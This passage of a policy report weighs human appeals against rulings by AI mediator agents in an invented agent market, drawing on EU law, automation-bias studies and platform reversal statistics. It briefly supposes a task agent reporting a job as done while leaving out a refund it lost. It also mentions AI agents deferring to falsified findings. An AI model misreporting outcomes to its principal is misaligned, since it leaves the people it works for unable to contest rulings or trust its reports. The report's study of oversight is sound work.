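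The operator can make the minimum less restrictive by letting a trader combine rulings that depend on the same question into one appeal. A seller that loses 30 cents on every order because the mediator agent misreads "Quick-Fit" could then appeal those rulings together, even if no single order justifies an appeal. The random audit should also cover rulings below the minimum, so that somebody checks them occasionally.

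### Where the law requires a person

EU law already requires human involvement in some cases. Its two main provisions protect the people and companies behind the agents but give the agents themselves no rights.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the individual's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the individual can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

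Article 22 applies to a dispute between agents when the ruling affects an individual significantly enough. If the seller agent in the translation dispute works for a company, the company can't rely on the article. If it works for a self-employed translator, the article would probably cover her removal from the market, because that takes away her income, but probably not a $1.50 refund.

Two court decisions from 2023 suggest that operators can't easily avoid the article. An Amsterdam appeals court applied it to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a mediator agent's finding of misconduct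 could count as a decision if other markets turn the translator away because of it.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms, including companies, at least six months to complain free of charge after a platform removes their content or suspends their account on the grounds that the content was illegal or broke the platform's terms. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. Most small platforms are exempt from these duties.

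An agent market that publishes its traders' listings could well count as an online platform. Article 20 would then cover the removal of a seller for a false listing, but not a ruling on who gets the $40. It is less clear whether it would cover removal for repeated late delivery, because the article concerns content and not conduct in general. Where Article 20 applies, the mediator agent may make the original decision, but the operator can't leave the complaint to a second AI panel like GenLayer's.

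### Who may appeal

A losing agent can write an appeal in seconds at almost no cost. If every loser in the invented market appealed, reviewers would need 250 hours a day to handle the 1,000 appeals, the same time they would need to approve every ruling.

Stone lets agents flag a problem, but only a principal can file the dispute. This fits the law, since the principal is the party to the contract. The flag expires if the principal doesn't act on it within 72 hours, or within 14 days in the top tier. But many principals won't spend ten minutes on a $40 job, even when their agent is right. Kotecha instead has the claimant's agent file the dispute.

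As a compromise, the principal could set a policy in advance. A translation company could let its agent appeal any loss above $20, provided the agent points to a specific document that the mediator agent overlooked or misread. The market would count these appeals toward the company's allowance, so an agent that appealed everything would soon use it up. Stone similarly allows a principal to name a delegate, such as a compliance team, to file appeals on its behalf. For removals, the principal should confirm the appeal personally, because the agent may have caused the problem.

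Third parties need a narrower right to appeal. Suppose the seller agent had hired another agent to check the part numbers, and the mediator blames that agent in its ruling. The checker was not a party and may have had no chance to answer. It should be able to contest the finding about itself, but not who gets the $40. Giving outsiders a general right to appeal would let a competitor hold up a rival's payments.

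### How the principal learns of the ruling

A principal can't appeal a ruling without knowing about it. The market should not rely on the task agent to tell the principal, because the agent may have finished its session, or it may report the job as done and leave out the refund.

The notice should go directly to the principal and give the result, the reasons, the deadline and a way to appeal. Sanctions and large losses justify an immediate message. The rest are better sent in a daily summary, because a company with 50 small disputes a day would soon ignore 50 separate messages. The summary could group losses by cause, which would help the company spot a recurring misreading that no single ruling would reveal.

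### How long the parties have

A short deadline for appeals protects the winner, who can't safely spend the money until it passes, but people can miss it while they are asleep. Stone allows 12 hours to appeal in the tier for ordinary disputes and 48 hours in the top tier, where people decide. Only principals can file an appeal, and although 12 hours is enough for an agent, it is too short for a principal, because a ruling made at 7 p.m. would be final by 7 the next morning.

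In the invented market, a week would be a reasonable time to appeal a payment ruling, counted from when the principal is notified rather than from the ruling. The time to appeal a sanction should be longer because its effects continue. In the EU, the six months under the Digital Services Act would apply to many sanctions anyway.

The reviewer needs a deadline too. If the reviewer misses it, the case should pass to another reviewer, as it would pass to another mediator agent if the first were late. If a missed deadline automatically rejected the appeal, an operator with too few reviewers would have a reason not to hire more.

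### Fees and bonds

Charging for appeals, for example through a bond, discourages frivolous ones. If *S* is the sum at stake, *B* the bond that a losing appellant forfeits and *p* the chance of winning, an appeal is worth filing only when

*p* > *B* / (*S* + *B*).

With a $10 bond, a party that stands to recover $400 should appeal if its chance of winning is above 2.4%. That threshold rises to 20% for $40 and 87% for the $1.50 refund. A flat bond therefore barely deters weak appeals over large sums, but it deters nearly all appeals over small ones, including good ones.

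Stone sets the fee for filing a dispute at 10% of the transaction's value, which treats transactions of different sizes more evenly. But only the top tier has human arbitrators, and its minimum fee is $50, so a seller who wanted a person to decide a dispute over a $40 job would have to put up more than the job was worth. Disputes above $1,000 go to the top tier automatically. In the lower tiers, AI panels decide, and an appeal changes only the size of the panel, from three to five.

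The draft refunds half of the fee to a losing party that brought new evidence. It refunds nothing if the claim was frivolous, meaning that the original record stood and the party had nothing new to add. This is a sensible way to reward evidence, but it is hard on a seller who complains only that the mediator agent misread the existing evidence.

Whether a bond is worthwhile depends on how many appeals are unfounded. With the invented rates, 40 of the 140 daily appeals are unfounded, and they take ten hours of work, worth $300. Even a perfect filter could save no more than that. Suppose a $10 bond stopped 30 of the unfounded appeals and 30 of the 100 justified ones. It would save 15 hours of work a day, worth $450. But if the average dispute is about $40, it would also leave an extra $1,200 a day with the wrong party, which outweighs the saving.

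The sums change if losing agents appeal everything. The 800 unfounded appeals would then cost $6,000 a day, and some deterrent would be essential.

A bond mostly shuts out traders with little spare cash, including sellers whose money is already in escrow because of the dispute. A large company would barely notice it. An allowance of free appeals is fairer. For example, each principal could lose three appeals a month before having to post a bond for any more. The operator would have to check that traders didn't open extra accounts to get extra appeals.

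The market could also pay for the reviews itself. The 35 hours cost $1,050 a day, or about five cents for each of the market's 20,000 daily jobs. Since anyone might need an appeal, adding a five-cent fee to every job seems better than charging the losers $10. The Digital Services Act requires complaints made under it to be free, which would be hard to reconcile with a bond.

### Whether the ruling takes effect during the appeal

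A stay suspends a ruling's effect while an appeal is pending. Without a stay, a seller may win its appeal and find that the buyer has emptied its account and left. But a party that expects to lose can appeal just to get the stay and delay payment.

Holding disputed payments ties up money even when nobody appeals. To protect every possible appellant, the invented market would have to keep each disputed payment in escrow for the full week. If the average dispute is about $40, that would freeze $280,000 at any time. The market could instead pay out at once and take the money back when a reviewer reverses the ruling. If reviewers reversed all 100 wrong rulings that parties appealed each day, it would have to recover $4,000 a day. It could deduct this from the winners' later earnings, which works for established traders but not for new ones. So the market could pay established traders immediately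 and hold payments to new traders, who would be at a disadvantage only temporarily.

An appeal should usually pause a sanction until the reviewer decides, because a seller can't recover the sales it lost during a month's suspension. Ruan goes further and puts verification, with escalation to the Judicial DAO, before any irreversible action. If a seller might do serious harm in the meantime, such as by sending buyers infected files, the block on new jobs should continue, but the reviewer should take that case before others.

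### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer needs at least the full record of the ruling. The task agent's log can also be valuable, because it might show that the seller agent had compared "Quick-Fit" with a list of trademarks before leaving it in English, or that it had never opened the page.

Logs also contain secrets. The buyer agent's log might record that its principal would have paid $70 for the $40 job. If the seller sees that figure, the buyer will pay more next time. But if only the reviewer sees the log, the seller can't respond to what it contains. The operator can disclose the passages the reviewer intends to rely on and keep the rest private.

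A reviewer also has to know whether the record is complete. In Kotecha's design, the dispute service logs every step of a case, from the first filing to the delivery of the award, and each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so anyone can detect a deletion from the middle. The hashes can't be used to detect a step that was never logged. The American Arbitration Association warns that when agents trade at scale, the record of what they agreed may be partial, differ between the parties or not exist. The rules should state in advance which party a gap counts against. The fairest choice is usually the party that was supposed to keep the record, which is sometimes the market itself.

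Whether the reviewer should accept new evidence is harder to decide. The association's human arbitrator considers only what the parties filed, which encourages them to file everything the first time. This rule is reasonable for construction companies with weeks to prepare. In a market where a mediator agent rules within seconds, the principal may first hear of the dispute after losing it, so the reviewer should accept new documents if the principal had no real chance to supply them earlier. The other side must get a chance to reply.

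Some appeals would be unnecessary if the parties could correct mistakes sooner. The association lets parties check the AI's summaries before anyone decides the case. A mediator agent could likewise send both sides its summary of the evidence, without naming a provisional winner, and give them a minute to object. The seller might then point out the overlooked trademark message before anyone had to spend 15 minutes on an appeal.

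### What the reviewer may change

A reviewer could either decide the case afresh or uphold the ruling unless it was clearly wrong. The second standard is quicker and makes rulings more predictable, but it would leave bias uncorrected in close cases like the three "Quick-Fit" pages. The reviewer should therefore reconsider any contested finding afresh and leave the uncontested ones alone, which in the translation dispute means looking at three pages instead of 400.

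The reviewer should also be able to change the remedy without changing the winner. If the trademark message is genuine, the seller still has 12 pages to redo, but the refund for missing the deadline falls from $1.50 to $1.20. If the reviewer could only uphold or reverse the ruling, either choice would be wrong.

Whoever sets up the appeal also has to decide whether an appellant can end up worse off. If appealing can't make things worse, there is little reason not to try, but the risk of a harsher penalty may deter sellers with good cases, particularly when they could be removed instead of suspended. A fair rule would let the reviewer increase a penalty only if the other side or the operator had also appealed.

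When a reviewer overturns a finding, the market should correct every copy of it. If the reviewer clears the seller of faking its work, the market has to delete the mark and notify the buyers and outside services that received it. Returning the $40 does little for the seller if every buyer agent still avoids it.

The reviewer should also report why the ruling was wrong, so that the operator can find and rerun other cases with the same fault. One successful appeal can then help correct some of the 100 wrong rulings a day that nobody appealed.

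## Whether human review corrects wrong rulings

An appeal can have fair deadlines, low fees and a complete record and still correct nothing, because the reviewer may simply agree with whatever the mediator agent decided. The argument for paying human reviewers rests on four premises:

1. People make different mistakes from language models, so they catch errors that a second model would repeat.
2. A person can take responsibility for a decision.
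3. A person can notice that a rule itself is wrong.
4. Principals deserve an answer from another person.

### Whether people still catch errors after seeing the ruling

Kohli estimates that a human panel provides about twice as many effective votes as a panel of models, which suggests that people who judge a case from scratch make different mistakes from models. But a reviewer on appeal usually knows what the mediator agent decided. A reviewer with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, will repeat the machine's mistakes.

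*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

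People trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by it. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and for half of the physicians the researchers had planted errors in three of these. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Both groups had correct recommendations on the other three cases, so the gap on the cases with errors was probably about twice the overall gap. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

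Training may still help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues think their training contributed to this, but could not prove it.

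*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Experts doing their own kind of work showed much weaker bias or none, with the clear exception of the radiologists. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

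None of these experiments involved an appeal, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. An appeal has the advantage that somebody has already objected. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily spotted faulty code when a visible check failed, but when a defect passed every visible check, they often missed it and remained highly confident, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault.

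In the translation dispute, an appeal works much like a failed check if it points to the message identifying "Quick-Fit" as a trademark, but not if it merely calls the ruling unfair. The market should therefore ask appellants to name the finding they dispute and the evidence against it. Reviewers will probably do worse in random audits, where nobody has pointed to a problem.

The objection that human reviewers approve rulings without scrutiny is partly right. Automation bias is strong enough to make an appeal ineffective, but it varies so much that the design of the review probably matters a great deal.

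### Making it easier to disagree with the mediator

The simplest precaution is to have the reviewer answer the disputed question before seeing the mediator agent's answer. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, describes this practice in AI-assisted radiology. In the market, the reviewer would see the three pages, the order and both sides' statements, and would record whether "Quick-Fit" is a brand name before seeing the ruling. The market would also have to hide which side appealed, since the reviewer could otherwise work out who had lost.

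Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on what they see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people can't reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone. But a full log can also mislead them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two. Others accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of that process was the least effective of three summaries for finding errors.

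The best of the three set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. An interface based on it helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. An operator should therefore show reviewers the requirements and the evidence side by side, and should not assume that faster reviews are more accurate.

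Warnings from other models can help reviewers catch errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians. Half saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations alone. The other half also saw its benchmark accuracy and a traffic light showing how three models from different families rated the accuracy of each recommendation. This second group scored 7.6 points higher. A market could flag rulings on which other models disagree. It should not show a green light when they agree, because models share many errors, and the light would reassure the reviewer when the models share one, which is when a person is most useful.

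### Who is responsible for the outcome

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for holding someone responsible for what an automated system does. The system has to respond to that person's reasons, and its behaviour has to be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A market reviewer who clicks "confirm" 300 times a day meets neither condition, but one who has read the evidence meets both if the software carries out their decision.

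TechDispatch recounts how, from 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to compare welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and send out debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and could stop them. But management set targets for volume, and many employees processed the notices without a proper review. Blaming those employees would have let the people who set the targets escape responsibility. TechDispatch warns more generally against using human overseers as scapegoats.

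Responsibility is also a weaker reason for case-by-case human review than it seems, because an operator can accept liability for its mediator agent's mistakes without having anyone read individual appeals. Human review does provide a named person who can explain a particular decision, which matters for a seller facing removal but hardly for a 30-cent refund.

### Noticing that a rule is wrong

Experienced people depart from rules that produce bad results. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators with an average of 13.6 years' experience and found that they often had to improvise in situations their training didn't cover. One workplace mediator told them, "Sometimes I'll break rules if it feels right". The human judges in *Judge AI* similarly departed from precedents.

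The mediators could not impose an outcome, so the parties could reject a bad improvisation. A reviewer's decision binds the parties, and discretion allows the reviewer's own prejudices to influence it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some had advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, some had advice from an AI that ignored both, and some had no AI. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those whose AI used gender and nationality that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

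In a summary of the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that people followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Random choices between two applicants would match the advice half the time, so people weren't obeying it blindly. But the warning did not make them more sceptical of the biased AI, and some overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer paid by the market could easily put the interests of its biggest sellers ahead of fairness in the same way.

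People can therefore spot a bad rule, but a reviewer should not quietly ignore it in one case. Rule 6 of the invented market counts gaps in an order against whoever wrote it. Suppose a buyer loses under this rule because the order form had no field for the dialect of Spanish. The reviewer could report the fault so that the operator adds the field for everyone. The operator could refund this buyer from its own funds, so that the seller doesn't have to pay for following the published rules.

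### Whether the principals deserve a human answer

Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos argue in *Decentralised Justice* (2026) that a court's legitimacy depends on how it reaches and explains its decisions and how people can contest them, as well as on accuracy. A seller who loses her income because of a mediator agent's ruling has a strong claim to the same treatment. EU law already gives some people and companies a right to human involvement. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), says that human intervention after an automated decision can't be "tokenistic".

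This argument is harder to extend to every dispute among agents. A company with 50 small disputes a day would probably prefer a quick, correct refund to a personal letter. A model can also write down its reasons, although they may not be what produced its answer. The claim to a human answer is strongest when a ruling involves sanctions or large losses, or when a party says the process has ignored it.

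### Reversal rates on online platforms

The largest body of evidence on appeals against fast, often automated decisions comes from online platforms in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. The law requires qualified staff to supervise these appeals, but the figure doesn't show how many reversals came from a person reading the case.

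Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers just over 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026.

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine. Counting the default cases as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, but in those cases the platform had not supplied the content, so they show only that it failed to cooperate.

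User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, reports higher rates. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Two of the writers work for User Rights and the other three for a company that sells moderation services, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is valuable.

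These figures are good evidence that reviewing decisions can change many of them, but they apply only partly to the agent market. A platform often acts without hearing the user, so an appeal may bring in the user's side for the first time. A mediator agent has already heard both sides, so an appeal has less to add. Agents can also file appeals with far less effort than people can.

A common objection to human review is that it is slow, and Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. Part of that time was spent waiting for platforms, which have 30 days to supply the content. A market that already holds the order, the file and the messages could start a review at once. A human appeal would still be too slow for two agents that need the same server within a second. The market should settle such conflicts by a fixed rule and use later appeals to improve the rule.

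### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The Commission's 30% figure covers only appealed decisions, and people mostly appeal decisions they think are mistaken, so it can't be taken as the platforms' overall error rate. The Commission doesn't give the total number of decisions, which could be many times 165 million, and nobody knows how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

The choice of cases to appeal can have a large effect on how often decisions are overturned. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of decisions to leave reported content online. Roughly half of those cases came from three organisations that collect examples of hate speech, so the 63% partly reflects how well those organisations choose their cases.

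The reversal rate can also fall without any change in accuracy. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament, cites a test of large platforms by the campaign group HateAid. The group's complaints through the platforms' internal systems succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The platforms might have made better first decisions, reviewed complaints less carefully or received weaker complaints, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

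The invented market makes the problem clearer because its true error rate is known to be 20%. Its parties appeal 100 wrong rulings and 40 right ones a day, so a perfect reviewer would reverse 71% of appeals. If they appealed the same 100 wrong rulings and half of all the right ones, the reviewer would reverse 100 of 500 appeals, or 20%, even though the mediator agent was just as accurate.

### How many errors an appeal removes

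Suppose a reviewer in the invented market is right 90% of the time, whether the original ruling was right or wrong. The reviewer corrects 90 of the 100 wrong rulings on appeal, upholds the other 10, and wrongly overturns 4 of the 40 right ones. Another 100 wrong rulings never reach the reviewer. The market is left with 100 + 10 + 4 = 114 errors a day instead of 200.

| Reviewer | Wrong rulings corrected | Right rulings overturned | Errors left per day |
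|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Overturns 20% of wrong rulings and no right ones | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 20 | 170 |
| Right 90% of the time | 90 | 4 | 114 |
| Always right | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The second row describes a reviewer who nearly always defers to the mediator agent. Deciding appeals by coin toss would leave fewer errors. The parties do much of the work of correcting errors by picking out bad rulings to appeal, and a reviewer who defers this often can waste almost all of that work.

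Selective appeals also help answer the objection that people know less than the agents whose disputes they review, because reviewers then need less expertise. With these 140 appeals, a reviewer who is right only 30% of the time would still slightly reduce errors. If the parties appealed half of all rulings, right and wrong alike, the reviewer would have to be right more than 80% of the time to reduce errors, which means being more accurate than the mediator agent. When a case depends on specialist knowledge, such as whether a legal translation is accurate, the market still needs a reviewer with that knowledge.

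Cost is a better objection. The 35 hours of review cost $1,050 a day at the assumed wage, and the 90% reviewer removes 86 errors, at about $12 per error. That is reasonable when the average dispute is worth about $40. A reviewer who spent the same time but removed only 20 errors would cost more than $52 per error.

The choice of mediator agent also affects how much human review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. An operator comparing mediator agents should also measure how much human review each needs to reach the target reliability.

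Even a perfect reviewer would leave 100 errors a day, because 100 wrong rulings are never appealed. Getting parties to appeal more wrong rulings would help more than improving the reviewer. If parties appealed 70% of them instead of 50%, with the same 40 unfounded appeals, the 90% reviewer would leave 78 errors. Clear notices and free appeals therefore matter as much to accuracy as the reviewer's skill.

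### What random audits add

An audit covers rulings that nobody appealed. In the invented market, the daily audit of 50 rulings would include about 43 unappealed ones, of which five are wrong. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would correct four or five of the wrong rulings and wrongly overturn about four of the other 38. If one reviewer could reverse rulings alone, the audit would leave almost as many wrong rulings as before. An audit should reverse a ruling only if a second reviewer, working independently, agrees.

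The reviewer's mistakes also distort the measured error rate. Among all 50 rulings, the reviewer would mark nine of the ten wrong ones and four of the 40 right ones as wrong, so the audit would show an error rate of 26% instead of 20%. An operator that knows how often its reviewers err can correct for this. Subtracting the 10% false alarm rate from 26% leaves 16%. Dividing that by 80%, the difference between the 90% of wrong rulings reviewers catch and the 10% of right ones they flag, gives 20%.

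Audits are most valuable for finding faults that cause many errors. Suppose 30 of the 100 unappealed errors each day happen because the mediator agent ignores attachments. A 5% audit would include about 30 such cases in 20 days, enough to reveal the pattern. Fixing the fault would prevent 30 errors every day. TechDispatch cautions that sampling happens after the harm and gives no remedy to people whose cases fall outside the sample. The operator should therefore also rerun old cases that had attachments.

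### When an appeal to another AI is enough

The strongest case for leaving people out is that many reviewers defer to the machine anyway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight, because people who see many confirmation requests start approving them without looking. Another model doesn't get tired, and it costs almost nothing and answers in seconds, so it can hear appeals over sums too small to pay for a person's time.

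Suppose a second model in the invented market is also right 80% of the time, and its errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the mediator agent's, the average Kohli measured. On appeal, the second model would correct about 49 of the 100 wrong rulings and overturn about five of the 40 right ones, leaving 156 errors. The human reviewer leaves 42 fewer, at a cost of $1,050, or $25 for each additional error removed. On these figures, human review is worth paying for when more than about $25 is at stake, and AI review is the better choice below that.

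AI-only appeals therefore suit disputes that are small, reversible and frequent. A mistake over a small amount costs little, and the market can correct a reversible ruling after an audit finds a fault. When similar disputes are frequent, the operator can collect enough cases to detect a bias that no single case would reveal. The 30-cent argument about "Quick-Fit" meets all three conditions, while a removal meets none.

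An AI reviewer can also defer to earlier findings. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that the degree to which AI agents deferred to false findings depended on who had supposedly supplied them. The reviewer should therefore reach its own ruling before seeing the first one. People should still audit a sample of its decisions and hear appeals that allege a fault affecting many cases, even if each case is tiny.

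### Telling a working appeal from an empty one

Reversal rates are the easiest sign to collect of whether review works. In the invented market, the 90% reviewer reverses 94 of 140 appeals, or 67%, and the deferential one reverses 20, or 14%. But a perfect reviewer would also reverse 14% if parties appealed 100 wrong rulings and 600 right ones. A low rate or a sudden change is a reason to investigate. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. TechDispatch points out that this could mean either that the tool deserved their trust or that they had stopped exercising their own judgement.

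Time per case can help identify the worst reviews. If the market allows 15 minutes and the median appeal takes 40 seconds, reviewers are probably not reading the evidence in at least half the appeals. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a similar example from hiring, in which a manager rejects a candidate with one click because of a low automated score. A long review is weaker evidence of a good one, because the people who missed the silent defects in the programming study were also checking. The market should record which documents the reviewer opened as well as the time spent.

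Planted errors are the best test of human review because the operator knows the right answer. Airport security already does something similar by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately telling screeners whether they caught them. A market could take old disputes with clear answers, attach a wrong ruling and a realistic objection to each, and mix them with real appeals. No money would move in the planted cases.

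Even ten planted errors can separate the two reviewers in the invented market. One who catches 90% of errors has only a 0.2% chance of catching five or fewer, while one who catches 20% has a 0.6% chance of catching six or more. The operator also has to plant correct rulings with plausible objections, since a reviewer who overturned everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The planted errors should include some that several models make, because those are the most important for people to catch.

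A working appeals process should also lead to rule changes. The ICO's *Human review* recommends logging each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. It also recommends giving reviewers a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. If the log records 40 reversals in a month over brand names and the order form still has no field for them, the operator is correcting individual rulings without fixing the cause.

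The operator also has to check that reversals take effect. Eder and colleagues report that complainants to User Rights got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. The dispute bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms. An agent market can avoid this problem by having its software return the money and delete the mark as soon as the reviewer reverses a ruling.
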